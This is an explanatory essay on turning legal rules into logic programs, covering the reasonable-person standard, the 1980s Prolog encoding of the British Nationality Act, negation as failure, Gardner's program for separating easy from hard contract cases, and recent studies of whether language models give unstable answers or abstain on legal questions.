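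The standard itself is older. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages. Damp hay can heat up until it catches fire, and people warned him about it for weeks. He said he would "chance it". The rick caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement, and that he should not have to pay for lacking the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal asked instead what caution "a man of ordinary prudence" would have used. He reasoned that judging each defendant by his own abilities would make liability as variable as the length of people's feet.

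A court should ask what most people do if the stress in this phrase falls on "ordinary", but what people ought to do if it falls on "prudence". *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is evidence against relying on common practice alone. Two tugs without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

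Tobia tested the two readings in an earlier article, *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018). He asked people to estimate the average amount of something, the ideal amount or the reasonable amount. For the delay before a criminal trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, seven for the ideal and ten for the reasonable amount. He found the same order for other quantities, including loan interest rates, lawyers' fees and the number of days someone should have to accept a contract offer. Estimates of the average and the ideal together predicted judgements of reasonableness better than either did alone. Tobia concluded that reasonableness is a hybrid of what people do and what they should do, and argued that the law ought to apply it as one.

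His results might tempt an encoder to write a formula. Ten weeks lies seven-tenths of the way from the average to the ideal, so one could define a reasonable delay as:

R = 0.3 × average + 0.7 × ideal

This formula has several problems. Its weights come from the mean answers to one question and may not suit interest rates or haystacks. Tobia's participants reported what they believed the average to be, which may differ from the real one. Someone also has to supply the ideal, which is most of the evaluation the formula was meant to replace. If courts adopted a ten-week limit, prosecutors would plan around it, which would change the average and so the limit that the formula gives. The experiments are good evidence about how people use the word, but they do not remove the need for judgement.

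People can usually apply "vehicle" without trouble until an odd object turns up, but "reasonable" also requires an evaluation when every fact is familiar, as hayricks were in 1837. Legislators choose such words deliberately, as they do with "good character" in nationality law, because they want somebody to consider the whole situation. "Reasonable" may have open texture as well, but it would require evaluation even if no unforeseen cases arose.

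### One by-law with all three words

Suppose the council replaces its ban with a new by-law: no person may drive a vehicle in the park faster than is reasonable. In a formula:

Person(x) ∧ Vehicle(y) ∧ Drives(x, y) ∧ ¬ReasonableSpeed(x, y) → Offence(x)

The council could handle Vehicle(y) with a list that includes cars, motorcycles and mopeds and excludes canoes and crutches. A clerk could then look up almost anything that comes through the gate. New machines will appear, so the council also needs a procedure for adding them. Congress did this after *McBoyle*, though it took until 1945 to add aircraft to the theft statute. Until the council adds a new machine, the program needs a default, and the encoder should ask the council to choose it.

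Person(x) seems easy to encode when every driver is a human being. But if a gardening firm's employee speeds across the lawn, someone has to decide whether the firm has also committed the offence. To answer this, the encoder has to find out whether a statute or a court has made companies liable for offences of this kind; a longer list of the firm's features would not help. If nobody has decided the question, she should not decide it herself by choosing a data type. Once an authority has decided, the predicate is easy to encode.

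ReasonableSpeed(x, y) has to stay undefined if the by-law is to do what the council wants. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, list clauses about "reasonableness" among the main obstacles to automated judging, and note that a judge may not refuse to decide on the ground that the law is unclear. A program, unlike a judge, can stop at this predicate, record the speed, the weather and the number of people on the path, and prompt a person for a decision. The council could instead write "15 km/h" and let the program decide every case. Drivers would then know the exact limit, but someone who drove at 14 km/h through a crowd of children would commit no offence.

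## What happens when a statute is written as a logic program?

The park by-law has only a few conditions that anyone would dispute. A whole statute can have hundreds of conditions, and although most are routine, whoever encodes it must decide how to handle the rest. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without expert legal help. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) explain how they turned her translation into a working program. They estimated that the complete Act would need about 500 rules. By December 1983 they had about 150 of these, on acquiring British citizenship, running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

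The team chose this Act partly because it was controversial, and they hoped that formalising its new classes of citizenship would clarify the dispute. The Act was also fairly self-contained, and so new that no court had yet interpreted it. British citizenship depends mainly on dates, places of birth and the status of parents. Phrases such as "good character" occur only at the lowest level of detail.

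### Section 1(1) in clause form

The team wrote the Act in definite Horn clauses, which are rules with exactly one conclusion and any number of conditions:

A if B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ

A clause with no conditions is a fact, such as "William is the father of Peter". Horn clauses can't express everything that first-order logic can. For example, a conclusion can't be "A or B". But computers can reason with Horn clauses efficiently, and the programming language Prolog is based on them.

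Under section 1(1), a child born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if either parent was, at the time of the birth, a British citizen or settled in the country. Written with predicates, the team's version comes to this:

1. Acquires(x, d) if BornInUK(x) and BornOn(x, d) and ActInForce(d) and QualifyingParent(x, d)
2. QualifyingParent(x, d) if Parent(z, x) and Citizen(z, d)
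3. QualifyingParent(x, d) if Parent(z, x) and Settled(z, d)
4. Parent(z, x) if Mother(z, x)
5. Parent(z, x) if Father(z, x)

Acquires(x, d) means that x acquires citizenship on date d. The Act's "or" becomes two clauses with the same conclusion, since either clause is enough to establish it.

The team's first version of these clauses concluded only that x is a British citizen. When they reached section 1(3), which gives some children who did not qualify at birth a right to register later, they found that they also needed to record when a person became a citizen and under which section. Defining "parent" caused more trouble because under section 50(9) a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. The relation therefore had to be "z is a parent of x on date d", and the team had to change every rule that mentioned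 parents. They compare this work to choosing the axioms of a mathematical theory. The theorems follow rigorously from the axioms, but there is no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms.

### From Peter's citizenship to questions for the user

Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. To show Acquires(Peter, d), it looks for a clause with that conclusion and tries to establish each condition in turn. If a condition has clauses of its own, Prolog replaces it with lower-level conditions, until it reaches predicates that no clause defines. For those, it needs a stored fact, a calculation or an answer from the user.

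In Sergot and colleagues' sample session, the user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984, and enters that he was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983. The program calculates that he was born after the Act took effect on 1 January 1983. Clause 1 requires a qualifying parent, clause 2 requires a parent who is a citizen, and clause 5 requires a father, so the program prompts for his name. The user enters "William", who was born in 1952. No clause about births after 1982 can apply to William, so the program tries the rule for people who became British citizens on the day the Act took effect. After thirteen answers in all, it confirms that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). The user can type "how" to see the rule behind each step.

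Most of the thirteen questions are about births, deaths and names. One is whether William had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. The user answers "yes", but she would have to apply that Act to know this. The team suggest that a human expert or a separate program encoding the Act could supply the answer. An undefined predicate therefore only marks where these encoders stopped, which is not always at a simple fact.

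### "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character"

The team expected vagueness to be a complication. They named three phrases that the Act leaves undefined: being of good character, having a reasonable excuse, and having sufficient knowledge of English. They dealt with all three in what they called the simplest way, by assuming that the vague condition holds and stating that assumption in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character."

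This is sound logic. From the clause "C if A and G" and the fact A, it follows that C if G. The program has carried out every deduction it can and returns the rest of the rule. (This Peter must be an adult who wants to naturalise, because section 1(1) sets no character test for babies.)

A qualified answer is better than a guess, because the reader can see which question remains. But the program would give the same answer for a bishop and a burglar who had lived in the country for the same number of years. It can't indicate that the bishop would easily meet the condition and the burglar probably wouldn't.

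Sergot and colleagues mention a more ambitious method that they deliberately left out. It uses rules of thumb drawn from earlier cases to reduce a vague concept to concrete ones, though the rules don't cover every case. They wrote that they had not addressed the "much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning", and that their limited aim was to apply rules mechanically to individual cases.

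### The abandoned infant

Statutes often state a general rule and list the exceptions separately. To encode "unless an exception applies", the team added conditions that begin with "not", which ordinary Horn clauses lack. They interpreted these by negation as failure, which counts "not Q" as true when every way of proving Q has failed. People reason like this when a railway timetable lists no train at 4.10 and they conclude that there isn't one. That inference is safe only if the timetable lists every train. Negation as failure similarly assumes that anything the program cannot prove is false.

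The method worked for most exceptions in the Act but not for section 1(2), which concerns newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom. "Unless the contrary is shown", the law treats such a baby as having been born in the country, after the Act took effect, to a parent who qualifies under section 1(1). For the parents, the condition comes out as:

not [x was not born to a qualifying parent]

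In classical logic the two negations cancel, so the baby would need a parent who can be proved to qualify, which is impossible when the parents are unknown. If both negations are instead read as negation as failure, the program fails to prove that either unknown parent qualifies, concludes that neither does, and takes this to show the contrary. It therefore denies citizenship to the babies whom section 1(2) is meant to protect.

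| What officials know about the parents | Both negations read as failure | The Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | not a citizen | citizen |
| The mother does not qualify; the father is unknown | not a citizen | citizen |
| Neither parent qualifies | not a citizen | not a citizen |
| One parent qualifies | citizen | citizen |

Only the outer "not" should mean failure to prove; the inner one must mean that someone has established that the parents do not qualify. The team therefore wrote a separate clause that holds only if someone has identified both parents and neither qualifies. The clause needed a definition of "was not a British citizen", but the Act contains too many routes to citizenship for the team to write one, so they made the program prompt the user for the answer instead.

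The exercise also exposed a gap in the Act. If officials traced both parents years later and neither qualified, the program would withdraw its conclusion that the child is a citizen, because that conclusion rested on the lack of information about them. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this and thought the drafters had not anticipated it.

### Complete definitions

Negation as failure affects every predicate to which a program applies it, not only the exceptions. Clauses 4 and 5 give two sufficient conditions for being a parent. If the program cannot prove either, it concludes that z is not a parent of x, so it in effect uses a stronger rule than the encoder wrote:

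Parent(z, x) ↔ Mother(z, x) ∨ Father(z, x)

In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, Robert Kowalski, a member of the Imperial team, identifies the obvious problem with the method, which is that it supplies the "only if" half of a definition whether or not anyone intended it. Sometimes the drafters did intend it. Under section 37(4), nobody can have the status of a Commonwealth citizen except under the Act, so the listed routes are the only ones. But the Act contains no complete definition of "ordinarily resident". It rules out people who are in the country in breach of the immigration laws and gives a partial definition elsewhere.

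Kowalski proposed that encoders declare when they have given every clause for a predicate, and that the program use negation as failure only for those predicates. This would prevent the program from treating a list of clauses as complete when the encoder had not meant it to be. But an encoder can declare only that she has listed every way she knows of to satisfy the predicate, and if the concept has open texture, a later case may show that the list was incomplete.

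In the rule for abandoned infants, the team's clause for "not born to a qualifying parent" relies on a stated assumption that everyone has exactly one father and one mother. That must have looked safe in 1983, but British law has since allowed some children to have a mother and a second female parent, and no father. Suppose officials trace both parents of such an infant and neither qualifies. The program still searches for a father, finds none, treats the claim that the child has no qualifying parent as unproven, and makes the child a citizen. It does not prompt anyone for a decision, because nothing in its clauses marks the case as unusual.

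Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, use "open texture" broadly, for any condition that the law leaves courts to resolve case by case. They argue that programs of this type treat all their definitions as complete, which leaves no room for open texture in the definitions and puts all of it in the undefined predicates. The user has to resolve it by saying whether each predicate applies. The program therefore handles "aged over 65 years" in the same way as whether somebody had good cause for a late claim.

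This accurately describes how such a program is built, but the case of the two mothers shows that doubt can also arise about a predicate the encoders thought they had defined. Because the program relies on the user's answers, it also matters who the user is. A caseworker with authority to decide the application makes a decision by entering "yes" for good character, while an applicant who enters "yes" at home is predicting that decision. The program draws the same conclusion from both answers. Bench-Capon and Visser describe ways to relax the assumption of completeness, such as partial definitions and rules that support competing readings. These methods need a different treatment of negation.

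### Leith's objection

In December 1986, seven months after the Imperial article appeared, Philip Leith, a legal academic at Queen's University Belfast, attacked the project in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (Leith, 1986). He wrote that the team had a "muddled view of the legal process" and of how useful logic programming could be to it, and that the same mistake might affect the other fields in which they claimed success. In his view, a system that contains only the written rules assumes that clear legal rules exist and that people solve legal problems by applying them mechanically. Leith thought such rules were a fiction. The sources of law support different interpretations, rules have unwritten exceptions, judges can manipulate the rules, and much else affects the outcome of a case.

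Kowalski published an article about the dispute in the *Guardian* in April 1987. Leith later called his own paper a "strident critique" in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*. He recalled that people in Britain had come to see Prolog as the standard tool for legal expert systems, which are programs meant to give the advice of a specialist lawyer.

The team had answered part of this criticism before Leith published, by disclaiming any attempt to simulate legal reasoning. Kowalski and Marek Sergot explained their position more fully in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990). They defended simple systems that contain one fixed interpretation of a text as useful for some purposes, including routine administration of complicated areas of law. They accepted that ambiguity and vagueness call for more complex systems that can hold several conflicting interpretations.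 They thought these systems would also be better for advising citizens and testing proposed legislation.

Leith's objection is weak against the program as its makers described it. Somebody has to work out whether Peter's father was a citizen in May 1983, and the answer follows from the Act and a few records. Courts can add exceptions that no statute contains, as the New York court did when it refused to let a murderer inherit, but this does not make ordinary cases uncertain.

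The objection has more force against the claim that formalising legislation involves little interpretation. Sergot and colleagues report that where the text was imprecise or ambiguous, they could usually identify the intended meaning "with little difficulty". That was their own judgment, and no court had yet considered the Act. At least once they knowingly departed from the text. Section 1(2) implies that an abandoned baby is a citizen from birth, but their program treats her as a citizen from the day someone finds her, because the date of birth may be unknown. They call this a reasonable approximation, and it probably is, but it would not bind a court.

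### "Good character" since 2025

The fate of an undefined predicate depends on the people who supply its value. An adult who wants to naturalise as a British citizen has to meet the requirements in Schedule 1 to the Act. The main ones could be written as a single clause:

MeetsRequirements(x) if Residence(x) and GoodCharacter(x) and KnowsLanguage(x) and KnowsLifeInUK(x)

The Act does not define good character. Home Office caseworkers apply official guidance, UK Visas and Immigration's *Good character* (2017), which now runs to 62 pages. On 10 February 2025 the department changed the guidance so that caseworkers would normally refuse any new applicant who had entered the country illegally, however long ago. According to EIN's *Legal challenge to ‘good character’ citizenship policy set for High Court hearing*, caseworkers could previously disregard some old immigration breaches once a person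 had permission to stay indefinitely and had shown good character since.

The change affected people such as Ahmed Alibiari. According to Gherson's *High Court upholds Home Office’s ‘good character’ policy of refusing citizenship* (2026), he left Egypt at 18 because he feared persecution and entered the United Kingdom in 2016 hidden in a lorry. The Home Office recognised him as a refugee and later let him stay indefinitely, but refused his application for citizenship under the new guidance. He asked the High Court to declare the policy unlawful, arguing mainly that a refugee may bear no moral responsibility for the circumstances that made him enter illegally.

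He lost. Landmark Chambers' *Divisional Court hands down important judgment on “good character” policy* (2026) reports that the two judges accepted some people may not be responsible for entering illegally. But they held that the guidance did not have to mention this when describing when illegal entry normally indicates a lack of good character. As Gherson explains, the guidance allowed for exceptional cases, and the judges thought the Home Secretary, not the courts, should set the standard of conduct for new citizens. The High Court had already held in 2011 that she may rationally choose a higher standard than other reasonable decision-makers would.

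By the time of the hearing, the Home Office had replaced the guidance again. The version in force since 30 April 2026 contains instructions about children, victims of trafficking, and refugees who would have a legal defence to a charge of illegal entry, according to Duncan Lewis' *Divisional Court Rules on Home Office Good Character Citizenship Policy* (2026). Illegal entry still normally leads to refusal. Alibiari's solicitors reported in July 2026 that he intended to seek permission to appeal. The Home Secretary withdrew her refusals in three linked cases, and caseworkers must reconsider the applications, according to the High Court's *CBW & Ors, R (on the application of) v Secretary Of State* (2026).

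The clause above would not have needed any changes in February 2025 or April 2026, because the wording of the requirement stayed the same. A refugee with Alibiari's history who applied in January 2025 might well have satisfied GoodCharacter(x). A month later the same man, with the same history, would normally have failed it, and since the end of April 2026 the answer may depend on whether he would have had a defence. Tests based on decisions from 2024 would have started to fail in 2025, even though the program was still a faithful translation of the Act.

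Refugees arriving in lorries were nothing new, so this is not open texture in Waismann's sense. Applying "good character", like applying "reasonable", requires an evaluation, and the people responsible for it changed the standard. Gherson quotes a judgment that describes deciding on good character as "an exercise in assessment or evaluation" and holds that the Home Secretary has no power to waive the requirement. An encoder therefore has to include the condition without being able to define it.

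The programmer could choose a different predicate. Under section 6 of the Act, the Home Secretary must be *satisfied* that the applicant meets the requirements, so a more literal translation would be SatisfiedOfGoodCharacter(HomeSecretary, x). Once a caseworker has signed the decision letter, this predicate has a definite value anyone can check. But an applicant who consults the program beforehand learns only that he meets the requirement if the Home Secretary is satisfied that he does.

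Alternatively, she could encode the guidance as well as the Act. It is close to the rules of thumb that Sergot and colleagues left out, since it reduces a vague concept to more concrete ones without covering every case. The program would then have needed new clauses in February 2025 and again in April 2026, and its answers would have kept up with official practice. For the February version, the central clause would be roughly:

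¬GoodCharacter(x) if EnteredIllegally(x) and not Exceptional(x)

Caseworkers can often check illegal entry against records, but Exceptional(x) is another undefined predicate, and negation as failure makes it false by default. If nobody supplies a reason to treat the applicant as exceptional, the program concludes that he is not of good character.

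## Can a program tell easy cases from hard ones?

The British Nationality Act program gave the bishop and the burglar the same qualified answer about good character. A caseworker would get more help from a program that passed the bishop and sent her only the doubtful applicants. Bench-Capon and Visser report that people who wanted to build practical legal systems usually proposed a similar split. The system would decide only the easy cases, on which competent lawyers would agree, and not the hard ones, which lawyers could seriously argue either way.

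If a lawyer has to read every file to pick out the hard cases, she does much of the work that the program was meant to save, so the program needs its own test for hardness. That test can miss hard cases or flag easy ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases are hard, and that the test catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the easy cases. People then receive 180 files, half of which are easy, and the program decides ten hard cases as if they were easy. Those ten are the more serious problem, because nobody has a reason to look at them unless someone complains.

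### Gardner's test

Anne Gardner built a program designed to separate the legal questions it had enough information to resolve from those that competent lawyers could argue either way (*The Design of a Legal Analysis Program*, 1983). In her dissertation, *Artificial intelligence approach to legal reasoning*, she observed that legal writers had more often taken the distinction between clear and hard cases for granted than explored it. She proposed some "initial heuristics" for drawing it.

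Gardner's subject was how people form a contract, which normally happens when one person makes an offer and another accepts it. In American law exams, questions on this subject tell a story, and students earn marks for spotting the points on which lawyers could disagree. This suited Gardner, because a good answer sets out the arguable points and what follows from each, but need not pick a winner. Her book, *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning*, appeared in 1987. In a review with the same title, Evens (1989) notes that this area of law depends more on past cases than on statutes, so rules guide decisions but don't dictate them.

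The program stores its knowledge at three levels. The top level is a network of legal states, such as "no legal relations", "offer pending" and "contract exists", linked by the events that lead from one to another. The middle level contains if-then rules that define events such as an offer. The bottom level contains examples of things that do or do not satisfy the predicates the rules leave undefined. These examples are generalised fact patterns, such as a typical offer, rather than reports of actual decisions.

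Edwina Rissland, a computer scientist who works on legal reasoning from cases, says the program has about 23 legal states, 20 legal rules and 100 fact patterns. Greenspun, in *Computer-Aided Law?*, counts only four states and ten interesting transitions between them, so the two are evidently counting different things. On either count, it is a small program for a small part of contract law. Gardner also planned a fourth level to resolve the hard questions, but Susskind reports in *Critical note*, a review of the book, that she had not built it.

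To move through the network, the program has to establish whether the facts satisfy various predicates. If two competing legal rules give different answers, it marks the question as hard. If no legal rule defines the predicate, it goes through these steps:

1. It looks for a tentative answer in its common-sense rules, which hold everyday knowledge about objects and events.
2. If it has a tentative answer, it searches the examples for one that matches the facts and points the other way. If there is no such example, the question is easy and the tentative answer stands. If there is one, the question is hard.
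3. If common sense gives no answer, it relies on the examples alone. The question is easy if the matching examples all point the same way, and hard if they conflict or if none matches.

Suppose someone applied this test to the park by-law, using a common-sense rule that anything on wheels that carries a person is a vehicle, and a stored example in which a pushchair is not a vehicle. An ordinary car would be an easy case, because the rule makes it a vehicle and no example contradicts the rule. A pushchair would be a hard case, because the rule and the example disagree. The test would also class a horse as a hard case, because it has no wheels and matches no example, although few lawyers would argue that a horse is a vehicle.

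The result for the pushchair depends on a choice Gardner made. Gordon (1990) points out in *An Abductive Theory of Legal Issues* that a programmer could instead give the examples priority over the general rules. The pushchair would then be an easy case of something that isn't a vehicle. That result seems closer to what lawyers would think, but giving examples priority would also let one odd example override a sound rule without alerting anybody.

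The second step has the same weakness as the Nationality Act program. It treats a question as easy when a search for a contrary example fails. This is a form of negation as failure, and it is reliable only if the stored examples include every kind of case that could give a lawyer an argument for the other side.

### The salt telegrams

Gardner's main example is an exam problem about a carload of salt. On 1 July a buyer telegraphs a seller that he has customers for salt and needs a carload immediately, and asks, "Will you supply carload at $2.40 per cwt?" (hundredweight). On 12 July the seller telegraphs back that he accepts the buyer's offer, with immediate shipment and cash on delivery. The next day the buyer posts a purchase order that accepts "Seller's offer of July 12", but the small print on the back gives him 30 days to pay. Later that day somebody else offers the buyer salt at $2.30.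 He telegraphs the seller to ignore the purchase order and says he rejects the offer. The telegram arrives that day, one day before the purchase order.

Before the program could start deciding whether a contract existed, Gardner had to translate the messages into logical formulas by hand. In her formulas for the seller's telegram, she recorded that it presupposes an offer, that its content is the seller's acceptance of that offer, and that it is literally a declaration.

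The program first has to establish whether the telegram of 1 July is an offer. Nine conditions must hold before it can move from "no legal relations" to "offer pending". Two of them are arguable here: that the terms are reasonably certain, and that the buyer is apparently ready to be bound. The telegram specifies the goods, the quantity and the price, but not when the buyer will pay. It is also phrased as a question, so it could be a proposal or only an inquiry about whether the seller has salt to sell.

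Greenspun describes how the program's search through these conditions ends in eight possible outcomes. In one, the telegram is an offer. In the other seven it is not, but some of these are silly. One, for instance, treats the buyer's statement that he has customers as the possible offer. The program keeps two of the seven, one in which the terms are not certain enough and one in which they are, but the buyer does not seem ready to be bound. Since both leave the parties with no offer, the program merges them and follows up the two remaining outcomes, offer and no offer. Greenspun explains that a modern computer could easily search all the outcomes, but the person reading the result could not use a tree with thousands of endings.

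If the first telegram is an offer, the seller's reply may complete a contract, though a lawyer could object that eleven days is a long time to answer a request for immediate supply, or that "cash on delivery" is a new term. If the telegram is not an offer, the seller has nothing to accept, so his reply is at most an offer. The dispute is then about the purchase order, which the buyer posted before his rejection but which arrived after it. The program ends with nine analyses, each based on different assumptions about the arguable points, and does not choose among them.

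This output is useful to a student or a lawyer, and much more informative than "there is a contract, if the telegram was an offer". It doesn't show how often the program's labels of "easy" and "hard" would match lawyers' judgments. Evens reports that the book traces the program through several example problems with comments. Susskind, who had read them, still wondered whether Gardner's ideas would work in other, far larger branches of law. Annotated runs explain a method well, but they don't provide the two error rates an office would need before relying on the test.

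Gordon also doubts whether all the hard questions the program reports matter to the result. By his definition, a proposition is an issue only if it belongs to a minimal consistent set of assumptions that, together with the agreed facts, leads to the disputed conclusion. For example, nobody needs to decide whether a toy car is a vehicle if the toy never left the house. Gordon suspects that Gardner's program checks each question only against the rule it is working on. If so, it could send people questions that don't affect the outcome.

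### When every question has an example on the other side

Rissland objects that the test would fail with a realistic collection of cases, because any such collection always contains an example that supports the opposite answer. The second step would then nearly always find one, and the program would mark nearly everything as hard. Gardner avoided this by writing roughly a hundred typical patterns herself. A court's records, by contrast, contain badly argued cases, unusual facts and plain mistakes, and one of these could turn a routine question into a hard one.

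Together with the weakness in the second step, this means that whether the program classifies a question as easy or hard depends partly on how many examples are stored. It classifies too many questions as easy when it has few examples and too many as hard when it has many, so adding examples does not bring it steadily closer to the distinction lawyers make.

Rissland's remedy is to discard weak opposing cases. A program can easily discard decisions that a higher court has overruled, because a database can record them. But an opposing case may also be weak because its facts differ in some important way from those of the new case, and lawyers spend much of their time arguing about which differences are important. To program this part, someone has to choose which features count and how much. A different approach defines a case as hard when past decisions don't force an answer, and whether they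 do depends on how precedent works.

Lambert and Grunewald (1991), in *Legal Theory and Case-Based Reasoners*, doubt that cases fall into two classes. They treat "easy" and "hard" as the ends of a continuum and point out that much of a lawyer's work lies in between. In these middle cases, an expert would be comfortable predicting the outcome but accepts that a skilful advocate or an arbitrary judge could prove her wrong. Their program, OPINE, is meant for these cases. It compares a new case with stored ones, first by a loose measure of similarity and then by a stricter one. If the outcomes of the similar cases form a reliable enough pattern, it predicts an outcome. Otherwise it reports that it cannot determine a likely outcome from the facts. They had run only limited tests when they described it.

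The purpose of the program also matters. OPINE is for lawyers who advise clients. An adviser may say that she can't tell how a case will end, but a judge has to decide it anyway. An office that uses a program to make decisions therefore needs a person with the authority and the time to decide every case that the program refuses. If she has only five minutes for each, she may approve whatever the program last suggested.

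### Is it worth automating only the easy cases?

Bench-Capon and Visser object that separating easy cases from hard ones is itself difficult, and that "much of the essence of legal reasoning" seems to lie in resolving the hard ones. A system that handles only easy cases would therefore omit most of what researchers wanted to understand.

The second objection matters more to a researcher than to a benefits office. Susskind distinguishes "purists", who build programs to learn about legal reasoning, from "pragmatists", who want programs that people can use, and he counts Gardner as a purist. He defends the pragmatists by pointing out that a case can be easy for experts but hopelessly difficult for everyone else. For example, a nationality lawyer could quickly settle Peter's claim to British citizenship, but Peter might not know where to start. A program that answered only questions like this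 would contribute little to legal theory but could still help many people.

Susskind's pragmatic systems handle the first objection by relying on their users, who should be lawyers or at least know some law, to recognize unusual cases and put the program aside. This is sensible for a law firm, but it leaves the user to separate easy cases from hard ones. If a council installs an automatic gate at the park, or a department lets applicants use the program at home, no lawyer is there to notice that a case is unusual.

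Gardner's test would also miss the problem with Fuller's passenger, who dozed off while waiting for a train. Common-sense rules would classify him as asleep, and a search for contrary examples would find none, so the program would mark the question as easy and fine him. It would make the same kind of mistake with the memorial truck. Gardner's design can be partly repaired, because a stored example can contradict a general rule. If a judge lets the passenger off and someone adds his case to the examples, the program will mark the next dozing passenger as a hard case. But the first passenger still has to pay the fine or persuade a judge, and the repair depends on someone adding the right example.

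### The feature nobody recorded

Gordon tried to define a clear case without assuming that anyone knows every correct rule of law. He starts with the interpretations of the law that people have put forward, which may contradict each other. Roughly, a case is clear if some consistent set of these interpretations leads to one answer and no consistent set leads to the opposite answer. It is overdetermined if consistent sets lead to both answers, and underdetermined if no consistent set leads to either.

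Suppose people have proposed three interpretations of the by-law: cars are vehicles, anything motorised that carries a person is a vehicle, and toys are not vehicles. An ordinary car is a clear case because the first two interpretations apply to it and agree. An electric toy that a child sits in is overdetermined because the second interpretation includes it as a vehicle and the third excludes it. An ordinary bicycle is underdetermined because none of the three applies to it.

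The memorial truck is a clear case under this definition until someone suggests that a monument is not a vehicle. Gordon uses the term "latent issue" for a question that depends on an interpretation nobody has yet proposed. He shows that no program can compute a latent issue, because once someone states the new interpretation, it joins the known ones and the issue is no longer latent. He adds that a new interpretation may need a new predicate, such as Monument(x), so no fixed vocabulary can express every interpretation people may propose. This is very close to Waismann's reason for thinking that people cannot foresee every case when they write a definition.

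A simpler argument applies to any test for hardness. The program receives only a description of each situation, so the test must return the same result for any two situations with the same description. Suppose that a registry set up before egg donation records only who gave birth to each child. A woman who gives birth to a child from another woman's egg then has the same kind of record as any other mother. If the test marks ordinary births as easy, it marks hers as easy too. The registrar could avoid this only by having the test flag every birth, but then it would no longer separate easy cases from hard ones.

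A programmer can add a field for the egg donor once she knows that eggs can be donated. Before that she has no reason to, and this is the situation that open texture describes. A test can flag an unusual combination of the features it records, such as a wheeled object with no engine that weighs ten tonnes, but not a feature that nobody recorded. The problem doesn't show up in exam questions, because the examiner has already chosen the facts that matter, and Gardner then encoded them by hand.

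Gordon does not think this makes the distinction useless. He accepts Susskind's category of "retrospectively hard" cases, which looked clear until a court adopted a new interpretation and reached the opposite result. He argues that people plan under risk anyway and need only to know that some plans are safer than others. This is a good answer for someone deciding whether to sign a contract. An agency that wants to decide easy cases without human involvement needs something more, such as a way for the person affected to object, since the mother or the egg donor knows about the donation even if the form has no box for it.

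### Language models that flag or abstain

Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose, remove one limit of Gardner's program. They can read the telegrams without a person to translate them, and can take account of any fact the text mentions. Researchers have begun to measure whether these models can recognise a hard legal question.

A question may be hard if a model changes its answer when asked it again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested models for such changes on 500 questions from United States Courts of Appeals decisions in which a judge dissented. They used another model to condense each case into the facts and the best arguments for each side, with the names changed. They put each question to three models 20 times, with settings chosen to make the answers as repeatable as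 possible. They called a model unstable on a question if it did not favour the same party all 20 times.

Judges had disagreed about every one of these questions, so a model whose answers varied whenever a question was hard would have been unstable on nearly all of them. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6%, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The models also tended to be unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500, though that is about twice the 11 or 12 expected by chance. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from the particular model, and an office that used instability to identify hard questions would treat many disputed ones as easy. The study included no easy questions, so it does not show whether instability is more common on hard ones. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

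A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair gave the arguments different weight. A lawyer who read only one answer would have seen a competent argument for one side and no sign that the model could produce one for the other.

The other approach is to let the model decline to answer. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) adapted a test in which a model reads a passage from an American court opinion and chooses which of five holdings, or rulings on a point of law, the court was citing. He added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right, and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. He compared six ordinary language models with four "decision models", which give a probability for each option without writing text.

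When the correct holding was missing, the ordinary models still picked one of the others in 38% to 86% of items. Jev, the most cautious decision model, did so in 30%. But Jev also declined to answer 26.2% of the items that did contain the correct holding, while every ordinary model declined fewer than 8% of them. To explain the guessing, Demir cites Kalai and colleagues, who argue that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On Gardner's exam questions, by contrast, students earned marks for saying that a point was arguable.

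Whether Jev's caution is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Demir's percentages imply that Jev wrongly picked a holding about 503 times and abstained needlessly about 955 times. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the ordinary models, made about 631 wrong picks and at most 291 needless abstentions. Counting only these two kinds of error, Jev does better only if a wrong pick does at least five times as much harm as a needless abstention. That could well be true of a citation in a court filing, but Demir knows of no measurement of the ratio. He also ran the ordinary models at low reasoning settings, and other settings might change the comparison.

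Demir's test covers only cases where a model should abstain because the right authority is missing from the list. He knows the correct response to each item because he removed the holding himself. When a question is contestable, the authorities may all be present and support both sides. A model could learn to detect a missing holding and still give a confident answer on whether the buyer's telegram was an offer.

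Demir also tried accepting an answer only when two models agreed on it, and sending the rest to a person. Using a decision model to check Gemini in this way halved the number of wrong citations. But the split appeals suggest that agreement between models is a poor general test for easy cases. On those questions, pairs of models agreed between 70% and 79% of the time, although each model agreed with the court only about half the time. A rule that treated agreement as a sign of an easy case would have let the machine decide most of the questions that had divided the judges.

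## Can past decisions settle an open-textured predicate?

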